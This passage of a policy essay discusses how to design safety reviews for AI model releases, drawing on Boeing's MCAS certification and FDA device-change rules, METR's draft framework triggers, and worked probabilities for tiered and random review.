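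Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A team that does 62 checks a year may stop reading the results, especially if nearly every launch passes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that complying with every standard "does not necessarily ensure safety" when complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. It helps if the person who signs a check has to explain in a sentence or two what changed and what could go wrong. Inspectors can then see whether the explanation fits the launch or comes from a template.

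A rule also gives companies a reason to describe a release in whatever way brings the least scrutiny. In 2013, Boeing employees avoided separate certification of MCAS by describing it as an addition to an existing system, according to congressional investigators quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. One employee warned in an internal email that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". CBS News reported that Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone if regulators had required simulator training for pilots.

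An AI company could similarly call a new model an update, or split one large change into five small ones. Comparing each version with the last reviewed model removes most of the advantage of splitting. The FAA goes further and asks manufacturers to declare a planned sequence of changes at the start, then judges the changes together.

A company has a strong incentive to call a new model an "update" if updates need no review and new models need 30 days of work. That incentive is much weaker if both get a quick check and the results determine what happens next.

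### Tiered review and its limits

Under tiered review, a company runs quick automated tests on every launch and saves deeper study for a few. Medical-device law is similar in that manufacturers must review, approve and document every design change but submit only some to the FDA. The agency has since replaced the quality rules behind this system with requirements based on an international standard, but it considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar, according to a note added to its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017).

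METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample wording for AI developers. It would have them run lighter tests, which they could automate, at these points:

- each time effective compute doubles;
- after each phase of post-training;
- before new teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the company uses it to run significant internal operations;
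- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The model would then get a full assessment before it goes on the market, and another whenever its capabilities, behaviour or uses change materially. The most capable models on the market would also get one every six months, with exceptions much like those OpenAI uses for its European reports.

METR's draft is a better starting point than a rule about launches alone, because several of its triggers apply while the model is still inside the company. But METR wrote it mainly to illustrate how companies could follow the European code and Californian law, and explicitly does not claim that it would reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The exception for a company about to launch a more capable model could also let the company keep postponing an assessment if its launches kept running late. A drafter should not allow the exception twice in a row.

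Quick checks will miss some problems. Suppose five of the 62 changes in the imaginary year need deeper study, and the quick check has an 80% chance of flagging each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of flagging all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a company would miss at least one in about two years out of three.

If 56 launches pass and the company picks six of them at random for a full review, any particular launch has about an 11% chance of being included, and the reviews take 180 more days. The company would do better to focus on launches where a mistake would be most serious, such as those that give a model new tools or make it available to many more people, and keep one or two random picks to test its judgment of which launches are risky.

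The company also controls how often a quick check leads to more work. If one check in four did so instead of one in ten, the combined rule would take about 600 days a year instead of 302. A manager could therefore save a lot of time by slightly raising the score that triggers a full review. The policy should fix those scores before testing starts and require the same signed record for changing a score as for exempting a launch.
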